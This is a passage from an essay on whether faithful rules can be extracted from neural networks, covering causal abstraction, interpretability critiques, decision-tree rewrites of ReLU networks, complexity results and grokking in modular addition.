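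Zhou also assumed that rules which copy a network's behaviour closely enough will show how it works. The summing unit and the network with 100 hidden units are a counterexample, because the same rules fit both.

### States that satisfy a body of rules

Odense and d'Avila Garcez (2022), in *A Semantic Framework for Neuro-symbolic Computation*, define more exactly what it means for a network to encode a set of rules. They wanted a common definition for the many methods that build rules into networks, but it can also apply to rules extracted from a network.

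Their definition starts with an encoding function i, which says what each state of the network means. In the simplest version, each visible unit stands for a statement, which is true when the unit is on. One then runs the network and keeps only X_inf, the states that it settles into or keeps approaching. The meanings of these states, combined by a function Agg (in practice union or intersection), form a set of truth assignments:

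M_N = Agg({i(x) : x ∈ X_inf})

The network is a "neural model" of a body of rules L if M_N is not empty and every assignment in M_N makes every rule in L true. It is also a "semantic encoding" of L if, in addition, a statement follows from L exactly when that statement is true under every assignment in M_N.

Their first example has units A, B and C and a hidden unit h. The rules are "if A, then C", "if B, then C" and "A". A's bias keeps it on, and B's keeps it off. The hidden unit comes on if A or B was on one step earlier, and C comes on if h was on one step earlier. Suppose only B and C are on at the start. After the first step, A and h are on. After the second step, A, h and C are on, and nothing changes after that. This final state means that A is true, B is false and C is true, which satisfies all three rules.

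In ordinary logic, these rules leave open whether B is true, so the network is a neural model of them but not a semantic encoding. In logic programming, anything the rules do not establish counts as false, so B is false and the network is a semantic encoding of them.

This definition is too weak to test whether a network works by certain rules. A second network could have no connections at all, only biases that keep A and C on and B off. It would settle into the same state and so, by this definition, encode the same rules, even though A has no effect on C. Changing A's bias so that A stays off would turn C off in the first network but not in the second. A researcher therefore has to change something inside a network to find out whether it follows the steps of a rule.

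### Swapping inner states

Causal abstraction turns this idea into a general test, which Atticus Geiger and colleagues applied to neural networks in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021). A researcher writes a simple program that might describe the network and matches each of the program's inner variables with a part of the network. The researcher then runs the network on two inputs, called the base and the source. During the base run, the researcher replaces the state of the matched part with its state from the source run and lets the network finish, then makes the same swap in the program. If the match is right, the network and the program should give the same output.

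Causal fidelity can then be measured much like behavioural fidelity:

causal fidelity = share of pairs (b, s) for which N(b; H from s) = P(b; V from s)

Here N is the network, P is the program, b is the base, s is the source, and H is the part of the network matched with the variable V. Researchers call this score "interchange intervention accuracy". When the base and the source are the same input, the swap changes nothing, and the test compares ordinary outputs. A program that passes for every pair therefore also has perfect behavioural fidelity on those inputs.

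*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) includes an example of such a change. Given "false" and "true", a network outputs −1.2, which counts as "false". Raising its first hidden unit from −0.34 to 1.34 changes the output to 0.48, which counts as "true". Setting the matching variable to "true" in the program has the same effect. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) extends the test to nested swaps, where the source run already contains a swap.

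### Two programs for the parity of three bits

The parity of three bits is 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise. One program computes the parity of bits 1 and 2, then combines the result with bit 3. Another starts with bits 2 and 3, then combines the result with bit 1. The two programs give the same output on all eight inputs, so comparing their outputs can't distinguish them.

Now let the base be 1,0,0 and the source 0,0,0, and swap the inner value:

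| Program | Inner value in base | Inner value in source | Output after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bits 1 and 2 first | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bits 2 and 3 first | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the first program, the swap removes the effect of the 1 in the base. In the second, bit 1 doesn't go through the inner variable, so it still affects the output. Eight bases and eight sources make 64 pairs, and the two programs give different outputs for 32 of them.

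Suppose a network has a layer with two units, one carrying the parity of bits 1 and 2 and the other a copy of bit 3. If we replace the first unit's state with its state on a second input, the result matches the prediction of the program that starts with bits 1 and 2 for all 64 pairs of inputs. The predictions of the program that starts with bits 2 and 3 hold for only 32. No other way of reading the layer can make that program match, because the layer doesn't hold the parity of bits 2 and 3. The inputs 1,0,0 and 0,1,0 produce the same state in the layer, but that parity is 0 for the first input and 1 for the second.

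So "this network combines bits 1 and 2 first" can be true of a network, even though no one could establish it from the outputs. This answers the absence argument for networks like this one, because something inside the network carries the rule, and a researcher can find it without finding any written symbols.

### Rudin's dilemma

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that a separate explanation of a complex model "must be wrong". A completely faithful explanation would equal the original model, and nobody would need the original. Any other explanation is sometimes mistaken. One that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and a user who can't tell when it is wrong can't trust it or the model.

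Rudin adds that an explanation can match nearly all of a model's predictions and still be wrong about how the model makes them. COMPAS is a commercial program that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica approximated it with a linear model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin replies that age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a rule like "predicted to be arrested because they are black" could match the predictions of a program that never uses race. She would call such rules "summaries of predictions" rather than explanations.

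The first half of the dilemma confuses two meanings of "equal", behaving the same and being the same thing. The 2-of-3 rule always gives the same output as the unit with weights 3, 2 and 2 and threshold 4, but it isn't that unit. It also matches a unit with weights 1, 1 and 1 and threshold 2. Rudin could reply that one might as well discard the unit and use the rule, which is true, but it would mean that the extraction had succeeded.

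The second half assumes that an explanation has to cover everything. Thrun's rule for the robot arm covers less than a fifth of the arm's positions, so it is far from equivalent to the network, but it is never wrong about the network. A program that passes all 64 parity swaps matches one inner variable exactly and leaves out everything else, including the sizes of the weights.

A claim that rules are faithful is incomplete unless it specifies which aspect of the network they match and over what range of inputs. For example, someone can check the claim that the rules give the same output as the network whenever the second and third joints are within certain limits, but not the claim that the rules explain the network.

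Rudin's complaint about the 90% explanation still applies to rules whose errors nobody can predict. She recommends using models that people can read from the start, at least for decisions with serious consequences. She reports that three simple rules about age and past crimes predict new arrests as accurately as COMPAS. Where such a model exists, a court has little reason to prefer a network with rules extracted from it, but this has no bearing on whether extraction can be faithful.

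### Any algorithm in any network

A more serious problem for causal fidelity is that researchers are free to choose what counts as a "part" of the network. They have to make some choice, because *Finding Alignments* and most later work look for variables spread over many units. A researcher therefore first recodes a layer's activations as a new list of numbers and then swaps entries of that list. The recoding has to be one-to-one so that the researcher can translate the result back into activations.

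In the parity example, a network might have a layer that copies all three bits, with later layers working out the parity in some way that nobody has examined. Recoding the layer's state as "parity of bits 1 and 2, bit 2, bit 3" loses nothing, since bit 1 can be recovered from the first two entries. Swapping the first entry and translating back gives exactly the outputs predicted by the program that starts with bits 1 and 2. Recoding the same state as "bit 1, bit 2, parity of bits 2 and 3" gives a perfect match with the other program. Both programs pass all 64 tests on the same network, but in each case the recoding carried out the program's first step.

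Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this happens very generally. If researchers may use any one-to-one recoding of each layer, every algorithm for a task matches every network that meets five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one after another, as texts and digital images can.
- Different inputs produce different states in every layer.
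- In every layer, each possible output has some state that would produce it.
- The network's layers have room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network gives the right answers for the task.

The theorem covers swaps between states that actual inputs can produce. Under these assumptions, we learn nothing about how the network works from a perfect causal match with some recoding, much as we learn nothing about the rock from Putnam's mapping.

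The result depends heavily on the second assumption. Sutter and colleagues show that, ignoring numerical rounding, this assumption almost certainly holds for transformers before training. It is false for the two-unit layer that keeps only the parity of bits 1 and 2 and a copy of bit 3, and for a recurrent network that merges its states during training. The result therefore doesn't cover "any network", but it probably covers language models.

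Their experiments went further than the theorem by also matching algorithms to networks that couldn't do the task. In one task, a language model reads a short text in which two friends, Juana and Kristi, find a mango. The text breaks off after "Kristi gave it to", and the model has to continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one inner variable, which records the order in which the names occur. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, and only the larger ones learned the task. The algorithm matched untrained models of all these sizes almost perfectly when the recoding was flexible, in this case a trained network of eight layers.

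A model with random weights has no method for working out who received the mango, so the recoding must have supplied one. On a second task, comparing pairs of objects, flexible recodings of a small untrained network scored over 80%. With rotations, which are simpler recodings, the match was much worse in the third layer than in the first, which seemed to show where the network kept the information. That difference disappeared with flexible recodings, because the match was nearly perfect in every layer.

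Proving that a recoding exists doesn't mean anyone can find it. One algorithm for comparing objects, which begins by copying the first object, scored near 50% with every type of recoding tested, probably because even the flexible ones had too little capacity. The matches for the name task also held up on new texts only if the names had appeared in the data used to train the recoding.

### How many explanations fit one network

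In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted the explanations that fit networks small enough to search thoroughly. One network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed whether exactly one of its two inputs was on. They searched it in two ways.

They searched the network for circuits, subsets of its units and connections that give the right answers on their own, and found 85. When they labelled each unit in a circuit as a logic gate, such as "and" or "or", they found an average of 535.8 consistent labellings per circuit. They also started from programs instead, testing two candidates for causal fidelity. Both fitted perfectly, and there were 159 ways of matching them with the network's units.

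The results for other small networks were similar. Fewer than 2% had exactly one perfect match between program and units, and none had exactly one labelled circuit. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000.

These totals exaggerate the disagreement somewhat. Two circuits count as different if one contains a connection that the other lacks, even if that connection does nothing important. Two yes/no inputs also allow only four cases and 16 pairs of base and source, apart from the small amount of noise that Méloux and colleagues added, so a wrong program has few chances to fail. When they trained one network to compute several logic functions at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four functions. But some of the disagreement is real, because two different programs passed every swap. It also persisted in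 a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, where the last few layers alone contained 3,209 perfect circuits.

Méloux and colleagues leave open whether this matters. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe the world with different quantities but make the same predictions, and physicists use whichever is convenient. Someone who extracts rules to predict or control a network can also use whichever program is convenient, but someone who wants to know which steps the network takes can't. If two programs both pass, we can't tell from the swaps in which order the network combines its inputs. Choosing the simplest explanation only partly solves this, because it is hard to see why one extra unit should make an explanation false.

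### Restricting the recoding

One response is to allow only simple recodings. Allowing only rotations, or even any linear map, would rule out both of the recodings that made the two parity programs fit, because no weighted sum of two bits gives their parity. Odense and d'Avila Garcez similarly want the encoding function in their framework to be "natural", so that, for instance, small changes in a network's state mean small changes in what it represents. They impose no fixed requirement, because the right one may depend on the network and the logic.

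Some evidence suggests that simple recodings pick out something real. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* describes a network trained to classify whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, meaning both are "same" or both are "different". The obvious program compares the objects in each pair and then compares the results. Geiger and colleagues found no way to match this program to separate groups of units, but it did match after a rotation of the hidden layer. In the Pythia experiments, linear recodings came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model, and their scores rose roughly as the model learned the task. A match that develops as a model learns is better evidence than one present before training.

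The restriction still needs a justification, because some networks seem to store information in ways that no linear recoding can separate. Simple recodings may miss a variable that the network uses, but flexible ones may pick out a variable that it doesn't use. Sutter and colleagues call this the "non-linear representation dilemma".

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) showed in *Parasite Features* that linear recodings can invent variables too. They imagine a language model with an extra unit that registers whether a sentence is about a man or a woman but has no outgoing connections. A recoding that mixes this unit with the model's representation of singular and plural can make the subject's gender appear to determine whether the verb is "is" or "are".

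In an invented example, the gender unit is −2 for "man" and 2 for "woman", and a number unit is −1 for any singular subject. The verb is plural if the number unit is above 0. We can recode the two units as their sum and their difference (gender minus number). "Man" then has a sum of −3 and a difference of −1, and "woman" has a sum of 1. If we put the sum from "woman" into the run for "man", the sum becomes 1 and the difference stays at −1, which translates back into a gender unit of 0 and a number unit of 1. The verb becomes plural, even though the gender unit has no effect when the model runs normally.

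That rule is implausible because the model writes "is" after both "man" and "woman" without intervention. The same paper's second case is more troubling because the rule is plausible. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods of interpreting networks, proposes that a model adding two-digit numbers might have a variable for carrying the one. Replacing this variable's value in 27 + 64 (the base) with its value from 18 + 11 (the source) should remove the carry and change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to find such a variable in Llama 3.1 8B, a language model that gets over 99% of these sums right. A slightly more flexible linear recoding found one that worked well in swaps.

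The researchers then deleted the two dimensions that their recoding used. The model's accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, so it could add almost as well without its supposed carry variable. Networks sometimes compensate for missing parts, so this is strong evidence but not proof. The researchers also found that the direction separating sums with a carry from sums without one was perpendicular to the direction that changed the answer. For a variable that the model does use, whether a verb's subject is singular or plural, the two directions could be aligned. Passing the swap test is therefore not enough. Deleting the part should also damage the behaviour that the rule is supposed to explain, unless another part compensates.

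### Asking for new predictions

In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Jacqueline Harding and Thomas Icard respond to the theorem differently. They are willing to say that a network implements any algorithm that matches it under some recoding. An experimenter can at least use such a match to control the network in the algorithm's terms. But they think a good explanation should also help predict what the network will do with new inputs or after more training, and a contrived recoding is unlikely to help with either.

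The name task supports them, since the flexible recodings failed on new names. They also cite work by Jing Huang and colleagues, who used only linear recodings. Variables found this way helped predict how language models would handle variants of a task. For example, a model might have to judge whether a price lies between two others after the currency is changed from Canadian dollars to Turkish lira. Broadly, the models answered correctly when they applied a procedure they already had to the new question.

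This requirement rules out many recodings that only memorise their training examples, but it may leave several programs that generalise equally well. The parity recodings, for example, all generalise perfectly because the eight inputs they cover are the only ones. How far a rule should generalise also depends on its claimed scope. If the network treats lira differently from dollars, a rule that fits only dollar prices is unfaithful if it is offered for prices in general, but not if it is offered only for dollars.

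## When exact rules are too many to use

For many common networks, a routine procedure can produce an exact set of rules. One objection to rule extraction is that, even so, there are far too many rules to use.

### Rewriting a network as a decision tree

Many networks use rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which output their weighted sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose a network has one input, x, and two of these units, ReLU(x − 1) and ReLU(x − 3), and its output is the first minus twice the second. If x is at most 1, both units are off and the output is 0. If x is between 1 and 3, only the first is on and the output is x − 1. If x is above 3, both are on and the output is 5 − x. These three rules describe the network completely.

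Any ReLU network breaks up in the same way. For a given set of units that are on, the output is a single weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, because only multiplication and addition remain. The network therefore divides its possible inputs into regions and applies one linear formula in each. A decision tree can find the right region by testing whether each unit is on, one at a time, starting with the first layer. Its tests for later layers also use weighted sums of the inputs, because the previous tests have shown which units in the earlier layers are on.

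Aytekin (2022), in *Neural Networks are Decision Trees*, worked this out for several kinds of network, including the convolutional networks often used for images. *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) gives a formal proof for feedforward ReLU networks. Aytekin also claims to cover any activation function, but this is true only in a weak sense. A smooth activation function has no straight segments, so the tree needs infinitely many branches, and he concedes that this result might not be useful.

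Aytekin also trained a small network with four hidden units to compute y = x² for values of x from −2.5 to 2.5. It used a variant of the ReLU that shrinks negative sums instead of replacing them with 0. Four units allow 16 combinations, but many of the tree's questions turned out to be redundant, and only five rules remained:

| Value of x | Network's output |
|---|---|
| below −1.16 | −3.67x − 3.22 |
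| −1.16 to 0.11 | −1.00x − 0.12 |
| 0.11 to 0.32 | 2.37x − 0.50 |
| 0.32 to 1 | 0.55x + 0.09 |
| above 1 | 3.47x − 2.83 |

These rules show things that a test of the outputs could easily miss. The network's version of x² isn't symmetrical, although the true function is. Outside the training range, the network continues in a straight line, so for x = 10 it gives about 31.9 instead of 100.

### How many regions there are

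Each extra unit can double the number of combinations. Aytekin notes that a first layer of 64 units gives the tree at least 2^64 branches, or about 18 billion billion. Many of these branches may be impossible because their conditions contradict each other, such as x being above 3 but not above 1. With a single input, for example, one layer of n ReLUs makes at most n + 1 regions.

The number of straight pieces can grow exponentially with the number of layers. For inputs from 0 to 1, the expression 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − ½) rises from 0 to 1 and then falls back to 0, which makes two pieces. Feeding the result into a second pair of units that computes the same expression gives four pieces, and ten pairs give 1,024 pieces from 20 units. According to *Empirical Bounds on Linear Regions of Deep Rectifier Networks* (2018), Pascanu, Montúfar and Bengio had constructed networks with this kind of exponential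 growth by 2014.

In practice, networks usually have far fewer regions than this. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019) proves that, for an untrained network with random weights, the average number of regions along a straight line through the inputs grows only in proportion to the number of units. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019) reports that the number of regions typically stays low throughout training, even on tasks where more regions would help.

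But "few" is relative to an enormous maximum. The second paper's limit for untrained networks is roughly the number of units raised to the power of the number of inputs. For 1,000 units and 10 inputs, that is 10^30 regions, compared with about 10^301 combinations of units. For an image with 784 pixels, the limit is larger than the number of combinations, so it doesn't show that the regions are few.

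A more practical solution is to build only the branches that real data use. Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, run the training examples through the network and add a branch only when an example produces a new combination. Their method's running time grew with the number of hidden units raised to a power of about 1.4, compared with about 19 for an earlier exact method. They estimate that converting a network with 10,000 hidden units would take 3 to 30 minutes but need 31 to 630 gigabytes of memory. If a later input produces a combination that isn't in the tree, the method can add a branch for it.

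This makes it possible to build the tree, but people can't read it because each question can involve every input. Monke and colleagues therefore summarise the tree by showing how much each input contributes to the result.

Explaining a single decision takes much less computation. One run of the network shows which units are on, and this gives a linear formula that is exact for every input in the same region. But the region may be tiny. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* finds that in untrained networks, the average distance to the nearest boundary shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of units. In a large network, a slight change to the input could therefore change the formula.

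### Hardness results

A problem is NP-hard if a fast general method for solving it would also give fast methods for a large family of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Zhou reports that Golea proved in 1996 that extracting rules from trained networks is NP-hard in many cases. Golea proved the same about extracting rules directly from data, so the difficulty isn't specific to networks. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) shows that even counting a network's regions is NP-hard with just one hidden layer.

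Checking a rule is hard too. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2025) considers rules of the form "if the input meets this condition, the output meets that one". It shows how to turn a logical formula into a ReLU network whose output reaches 1 only for inputs that make the formula true. The rule "the output is always below 1" then holds exactly when no input makes the formula true, and deciding whether such an input exists is a standard hard problem. M-of-N rules are just as hard to check.

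Checking a rule is co-NP-complete. A single input is enough to refute a false rule, although finding that input may take a long time, and a true rule may have no short proof.

Wurm proves the same result for networks of on/off units with weights of −1, 0 or 1. These networks are equivalent to ordinary logic circuits, which are symbolic systems. So the numerical character of networks can't be what makes checking rules hard, and this difficulty doesn't support the premise that networks and symbolic systems are too different for extraction to work.

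These results also concern the hardest cases, and a particular network may be much easier. *Towards a theory of model distillation* (2024) gives a fast method for turning a network into a decision tree. Roughly, the method works if, for any path from the top of the tree, some weighted sum of the network's activations shows whether an input follows that path. It is faster than the best known ways of learning a tree from data or queries alone. Looking inside such a network makes extraction easier, but someone has to check that the condition holds.

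### How the choice of notation affects length

The single M-of-N rule "at least 10 of these 20 inputs are on" becomes 184,756 rules if each rule can only join conditions with "and", so anyone who says that a network's rules are too long has to specify the notation.

Researchers have long tried to choose a notation for rules that suits the network. In 1994, Alexander and Mozer described a method that uses "weight templates", the patterns of weights that particular kinds of rule would produce. The method finds the template closest to a unit's actual weights. It can express rules with "and" and "or", as M-of-N rules, or as nested M-of-N rules.

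Variables can save far more space. The rule "if X is a parent of Y and Y is a parent of Z, then X is a grandparent of Z" covers everyone. Without variables, covering 100 people would take a million rules, one for each combination of X, Y and Z. In 2004, Bader, Hitzler and Hölldobler wrote in *The Integration of Connectionism and First-Order Knowledge Representation and Reasoning* that every extraction method they knew of produced only rules without variables. Some rule sets of that period may therefore have been enormous partly because their notation lacked variables.

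Repetition helps in the same way. The folding network has 1,024 linear pieces, but "fold the range in half ten times" describes it exactly.

However, a short description isn't always clear. *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks* (Lee and Jaakkola, 2019) shows that M units can represent a decision tree with 2^M leaves. A network is therefore a very compact notation, but few people can read it. A richer notation helps only if people already understand its operations, such as counting or repeating. It also gives an extraction method more candidate rules to search through, and El Mekkaoui and colleagues already identify the computational demands of searching as the major problem for methods that test candidates one by one.

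### Odense and d'Avila Garcez's layer-by-layer search

At a workshop in December 2019, Odense and d'Avila Garcez presented an experiment in which they measured how long the rules for each layer of a network need to be.

To describe a hidden unit, they first chose the cut-off for "on" that gave the most information about the network's final answer. They then chose the cut-off for each of the unit's inputs that gave the most information about the unit. If an input had a negative weight, they used the condition that it was off. Finally, they ranked the inputs by the size of their weights and tested rules of the form "at least M of the top N". For n inputs, this means testing about n² rules, whereas the number of possible subsets grows exponentially with n.

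They measured a rule R in two ways. Its error, E(R), is 1 minus its fidelity to the unit's on/off state. Its complexity is the number of conditions it would contain if written out in ordinary "and" clauses. An M-of-N rule expands into C(N, M) clauses (the number of ways to choose M things from N) with M conditions each. They put this on a logarithmic scale that runs from 0 to 1:

C(R) = log(M · C(N, M)) / log(largest possible value)

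The method then picks the rule with the lowest value of E(R) + βC(R), where a higher β favours simpler rules.

One of their examples is a first-layer unit in a network that classifies pictures of clothes. The unit receives a patch of 5 by 5 pixels. As β increased, the method chose three successively simpler rules:

| Rule | Conditions when written out | Complexity | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-of-13 | 6,435 | 0.49 | 2.5% |
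| 3-of-4 | 12 | 0.14 | 4.3% |
| 1-of-1 | 1 | 0 | 13% |

The error figures in the table have been corrected. The paper prints them as 0.025%, 0.043% and 0.13%, but these are probably fractions with a percent sign added by mistake. The same mistake seems to appear for the final layer of another network, where the text gives the average error as 0.013% but a table in the paper gives the accuracy as 98.7%, which implies an error of 1.3%.

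The complexity measure doesn't account for how compact M-of-N notation is. It counts the 5-of-13 rule as 6,435 conditions, although a reader sees one line with 13. So a rule with a high score can still be easy to read.

The main test used three networks that recognise handwritten digits. Each had two convolutional layers, a third layer of 128 units and a final layer that gives the answer. Odense and d'Avila Garcez fed each layer its true inputs from the network, so errors in one layer's rules couldn't affect the next. In two of the networks, the third layer was much harder to describe than the first two, and only the final layer had rules that were both short and accurate. They think many of the third layer's inputs are too weak individually to be included in a rule but have a considerable effect together.

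They also tested the final layer on photographs of faces and on pictures of clothes:

| Pictures | Complexity with β = 0 | Accuracy with β = 0 | Complexity with β = 0.1 | Accuracy with β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 0.03 | 100% | 0.024 | 99.9% |
| Digits | 0.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 | 98.7% |
| Clothes | 0.28 | 99.3% | 0.06 | 98.8% |

These accuracies are less impressive than they look, because a rule for "this is a 7" that always answers "no" is right about 90% of the time. Cutting the error from 10% to 1.3% is still an achievement. However, the final layer's rules only cover which of the 128 units matter for each answer. What makes those units active remains unexplained, because the third layer had no good rules.

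The third network, which learned its first three layers by reconstructing its input pictures, was an exception. According to the paper's results section, no rules of any complexity were accurate for its final layer, but the abstract includes this type of network among the successes.

In another test, Odense and d'Avila Garcez used 1,000 pictures altered slightly to make the digit network misclassify them. The network got all of them wrong, but the extracted rules got 376 right. They suggest the rules may be more robust than the network. But the rules also disagreed with the network on at least 37.6% of these pictures, so their high accuracy on ordinary pictures doesn't carry over to unusual ones.

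The experiment shows that short M-of-N rules over single units often don't exist in inner layers, or at least that this search couldn't find them. It leaves open whether rules built from other conditions would work better. If a network's features are directions that involve many units, as research on superposition suggests, a rule about one feature could be extremely complicated when written in terms of units. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* looked for rules over features instead, with similarly mixed results.

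### Frosst and Hinton on hidden units

Odense and d'Avila Garcez were responding to *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree* (Frosst and Hinton, 2017), which argued that people should stop trying to explain a deep network's decisions by working out what its individual hidden units do. The causes and effects of a middle-layer unit's activity are hard to relate to the network's inputs and outputs, and each unit's effect also depends on all the other units in its layer. The network may also rely on a very large number of weak statistical regularities, some real and others accidents of the training data, and nothing in the network distinguishes the two kinds.

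The first two points are good reasons not to interpret units one at a time, but they don't rule out interpreting groups of units or directions. The third is a reason to doubt that a network's rules are true of the world. But a rule based on an accident of the training data can still be true of the network, and one of the main reasons to extract rules is to find cases like this, such as the horse classifier's reliance on a watermark.

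Frosst and Hinton also pursued extraction, using a pedagogical method in which they trained a decision tree to imitate a network's outputs. Each branching point computes a weighted sum of all the inputs and turns it into a probability of taking the right-hand branch. To explain a decision, a person looks at the weights along the most probable path. When the inputs are pictures, the weights can be displayed as pictures too.

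| Task | Tree trained on data alone | Tree trained with the network's help | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 94.45% | 96.76% | 99.21% |
| Outcome of Connect Four games | 78.63% | 80.60% | not given |
| Printed letters | 78.0% | 81.0% | 95.9% (several networks combined) |

The network's help improved every tree, but using a tree to make the decisions explainable still meant losing a lot of accuracy. On the letters, the tree made more than four times as many mistakes as the networks. The Connect Four tree did reveal something about the game. Its first branching point separated games with pieces at the edges of the board from games with pieces in the centre.

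Frosst and Hinton meant the tree to replace the network, so they reported its accuracy rather than how often it agreed with the network. Their results show that a tree of this size loses a lot of accuracy, but not that every readable description would.

### Lillicrap and Kording on the training recipe

Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, give a more general reason to expect long descriptions. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player needs only three rules to never lose. No such short set of rules is known for Go. People have tried for centuries to explain good play in books, but however many rules they write down, the ones they leave out still matter a great deal. Lillicrap and Kording think that recognising objects is similar, because the world is full of facts that don't follow from one another. For example, people know that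 balloons are made of rubber or foil, are often held by clowns and are red in a famous song.

They report that researchers couldn't easily compress networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, below about 100,000 adjustable numbers. Even the compressed networks weren't understandable, but the code that defines and trains such a network takes fewer than 100 lines. They conclude that a network can be described briefly by its architecture, its learning rule and the measure of error that training reduces. They accept that approximate descriptions can be useful for some purposes, but expect that a compact one wouldn't work in complicated domains.

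The training recipe explains how networks of a certain kind come to work, but not what a particular network has learned, which is what rule extraction is meant to find out. The same code could produce a classifier that relies on watermarks or one that doesn't, depending on the training pictures. Adding the pictures to the description would in principle settle what the network learned, but the description would no longer be short. *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020) raises this problem when it asks whether scientists' account of vision has to include all of ImageNet. It also suggests that shorter descriptions of trained networks may exist, since only certain sets of weights perform well and these might share some essential properties.

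Lillicrap and Kording's examples also don't distinguish networks from symbolic systems. If playing Go well takes millions of rules, an expert system for Go would need them too. Facts about balloons would take up as much space in a database as in a network. The description is long because of the task, so the argument would apply to any system that performs the task well.

A long description can also be easy to use if people can look up one part without reading the rest, as they do with an encyclopedia. This would work for a network only if its knowledge can be separated into entries, and the evidence from fact editing is mixed. Lillicrap and Kording themselves allow that someone might find an intermediate language for describing trained networks, or that future AI systems might understand networks that people can't.

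### Hendrycks and Hiscott on complex systems

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a network's behaviour by the workings of its parts. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argued that this approach had failed to give insight into AI behaviour despite years of effort. They blamed the assumption that a system as complex as a large network can be reduced to mechanisms simple enough for people to grasp. They preferred to work from the top down, starting with patterns in the whole system.

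Their opening evidence was that Google DeepMind had given this work a lower priority. According to the version of the essay on AI Frontiers' own site, the decision concerned only sparse autoencoders. Disappointment with one method is weaker evidence against the whole aim. A few months later, Potts (2025) wrote in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that the number of success stories in the field was rising fast.

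The argument gives some reason to doubt that anyone can describe a whole language model mechanism by mechanism. Even 34 million features left large gaps in the description of one model's knowledge. But a complex system can contain simple parts, as the final layers in Odense and d'Avila Garcez's experiment show. Rule extraction can also work from the top down, as pedagogical methods already do.

### Rules that nobody reads

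The argument that there are too many exact rules to use assumes that a person has to read them all. A computer can search a million rules for any that lead to a loan refusal because of the applicant's postcode, so a person needs to read only those. People use large databases and computer programs in the same way.

A computer can sometimes check a rule about a network without writing out the network's exact rules. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues checked networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, each with five inputs and 300 ReLUs. Each ReLU has two states, so there are 2^300 combinations, far too many to list. Their program, Reluplex, handles many combinations at once and treats a ReLU's two states separately only when it has to. It proved several rules about how the networks respond when another aircraft is in a certain position, and it found a counterexample to another rule. Wurm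 proves that checking rules is hard in general. It was feasible for these networks, but they were tiny by current standards, and some checks took days.

AI systems can also look for the rules. In 2023 Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used the language model GPT-4 to write a short description of each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. To score a description, they had GPT-4 predict the neuron's activity from the description alone and compared the predictions with the real activity. Only a little over 1,000 descriptions scored at least 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match. Much stronger models now exist, but they would improve the scores only for neurons that a short description can fit. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, AI systems had some early success in labelling the features of a simple 512-unit model, but by 2024–2025 the features no longer seemed clear.

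When an AI system does the analysis, people don't have to trust it for rules about inputs and outputs. If it proposes a false rule and someone finds an input that breaks it, running the network once on that input shows that the rule is false. If a checking program proves the rule, only the checker needs to be reliable. This works for "the arm is safe whenever these two joints are within these limits", because the joint angles are the network's inputs. It doesn't yet work for a rule like "the model never helps with a dangerous request", because nobody has written an exact condition that picks out the dangerous requests.

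## What has been recovered from trained networks

If rule extraction were futile, nobody should be able to write down the steps a trained network takes and show that it takes them. Researchers have tried this repeatedly, first with small networks and exact mathematical tasks, and more recently with language models. Some attempts produced an algorithm of a few lines, some produced a large collection of small rules, and some produced nothing usable.

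### Addition on a circle

Modular addition is addition that wraps around. With the seven numbers 0 to 6, 3 + 6 = 2, because 9 is 2 more than 7. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained small transformers to do this with 113 numbers. Their main network had one layer with 512 hidden units, and they trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon memorised those pairs but failed on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it began to get nearly all the unseen pairs right. Researchers call this delayed success "grokking".

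According to Nanda and colleagues, the trained network turns numbers into angles. To see how this works with seven numbers, place 0 to 6 at equal distances around a circle, so that each step is 360/7, or about 51.4 degrees. Then 3 lies at 154.3 degrees and 6 at 308.6 degrees. The network stores the cosine and sine of each angle, which are −0.90 and 0.43 for 3, and 0.62 and −0.78 for 6. Two standard identities then give the cosine and sine of the combined angle:

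cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y = (−0.90)(0.62) − (0.43)(−0.78) = −0.22

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y = (0.43)(0.62) + (−0.90)(−0.78) = 0.97

These values correspond to an angle of 102.9 degrees, which is the position of 2. The network scores each candidate answer by the cosine of the angle between it and this point. The right answer scores 1 and the others score less.

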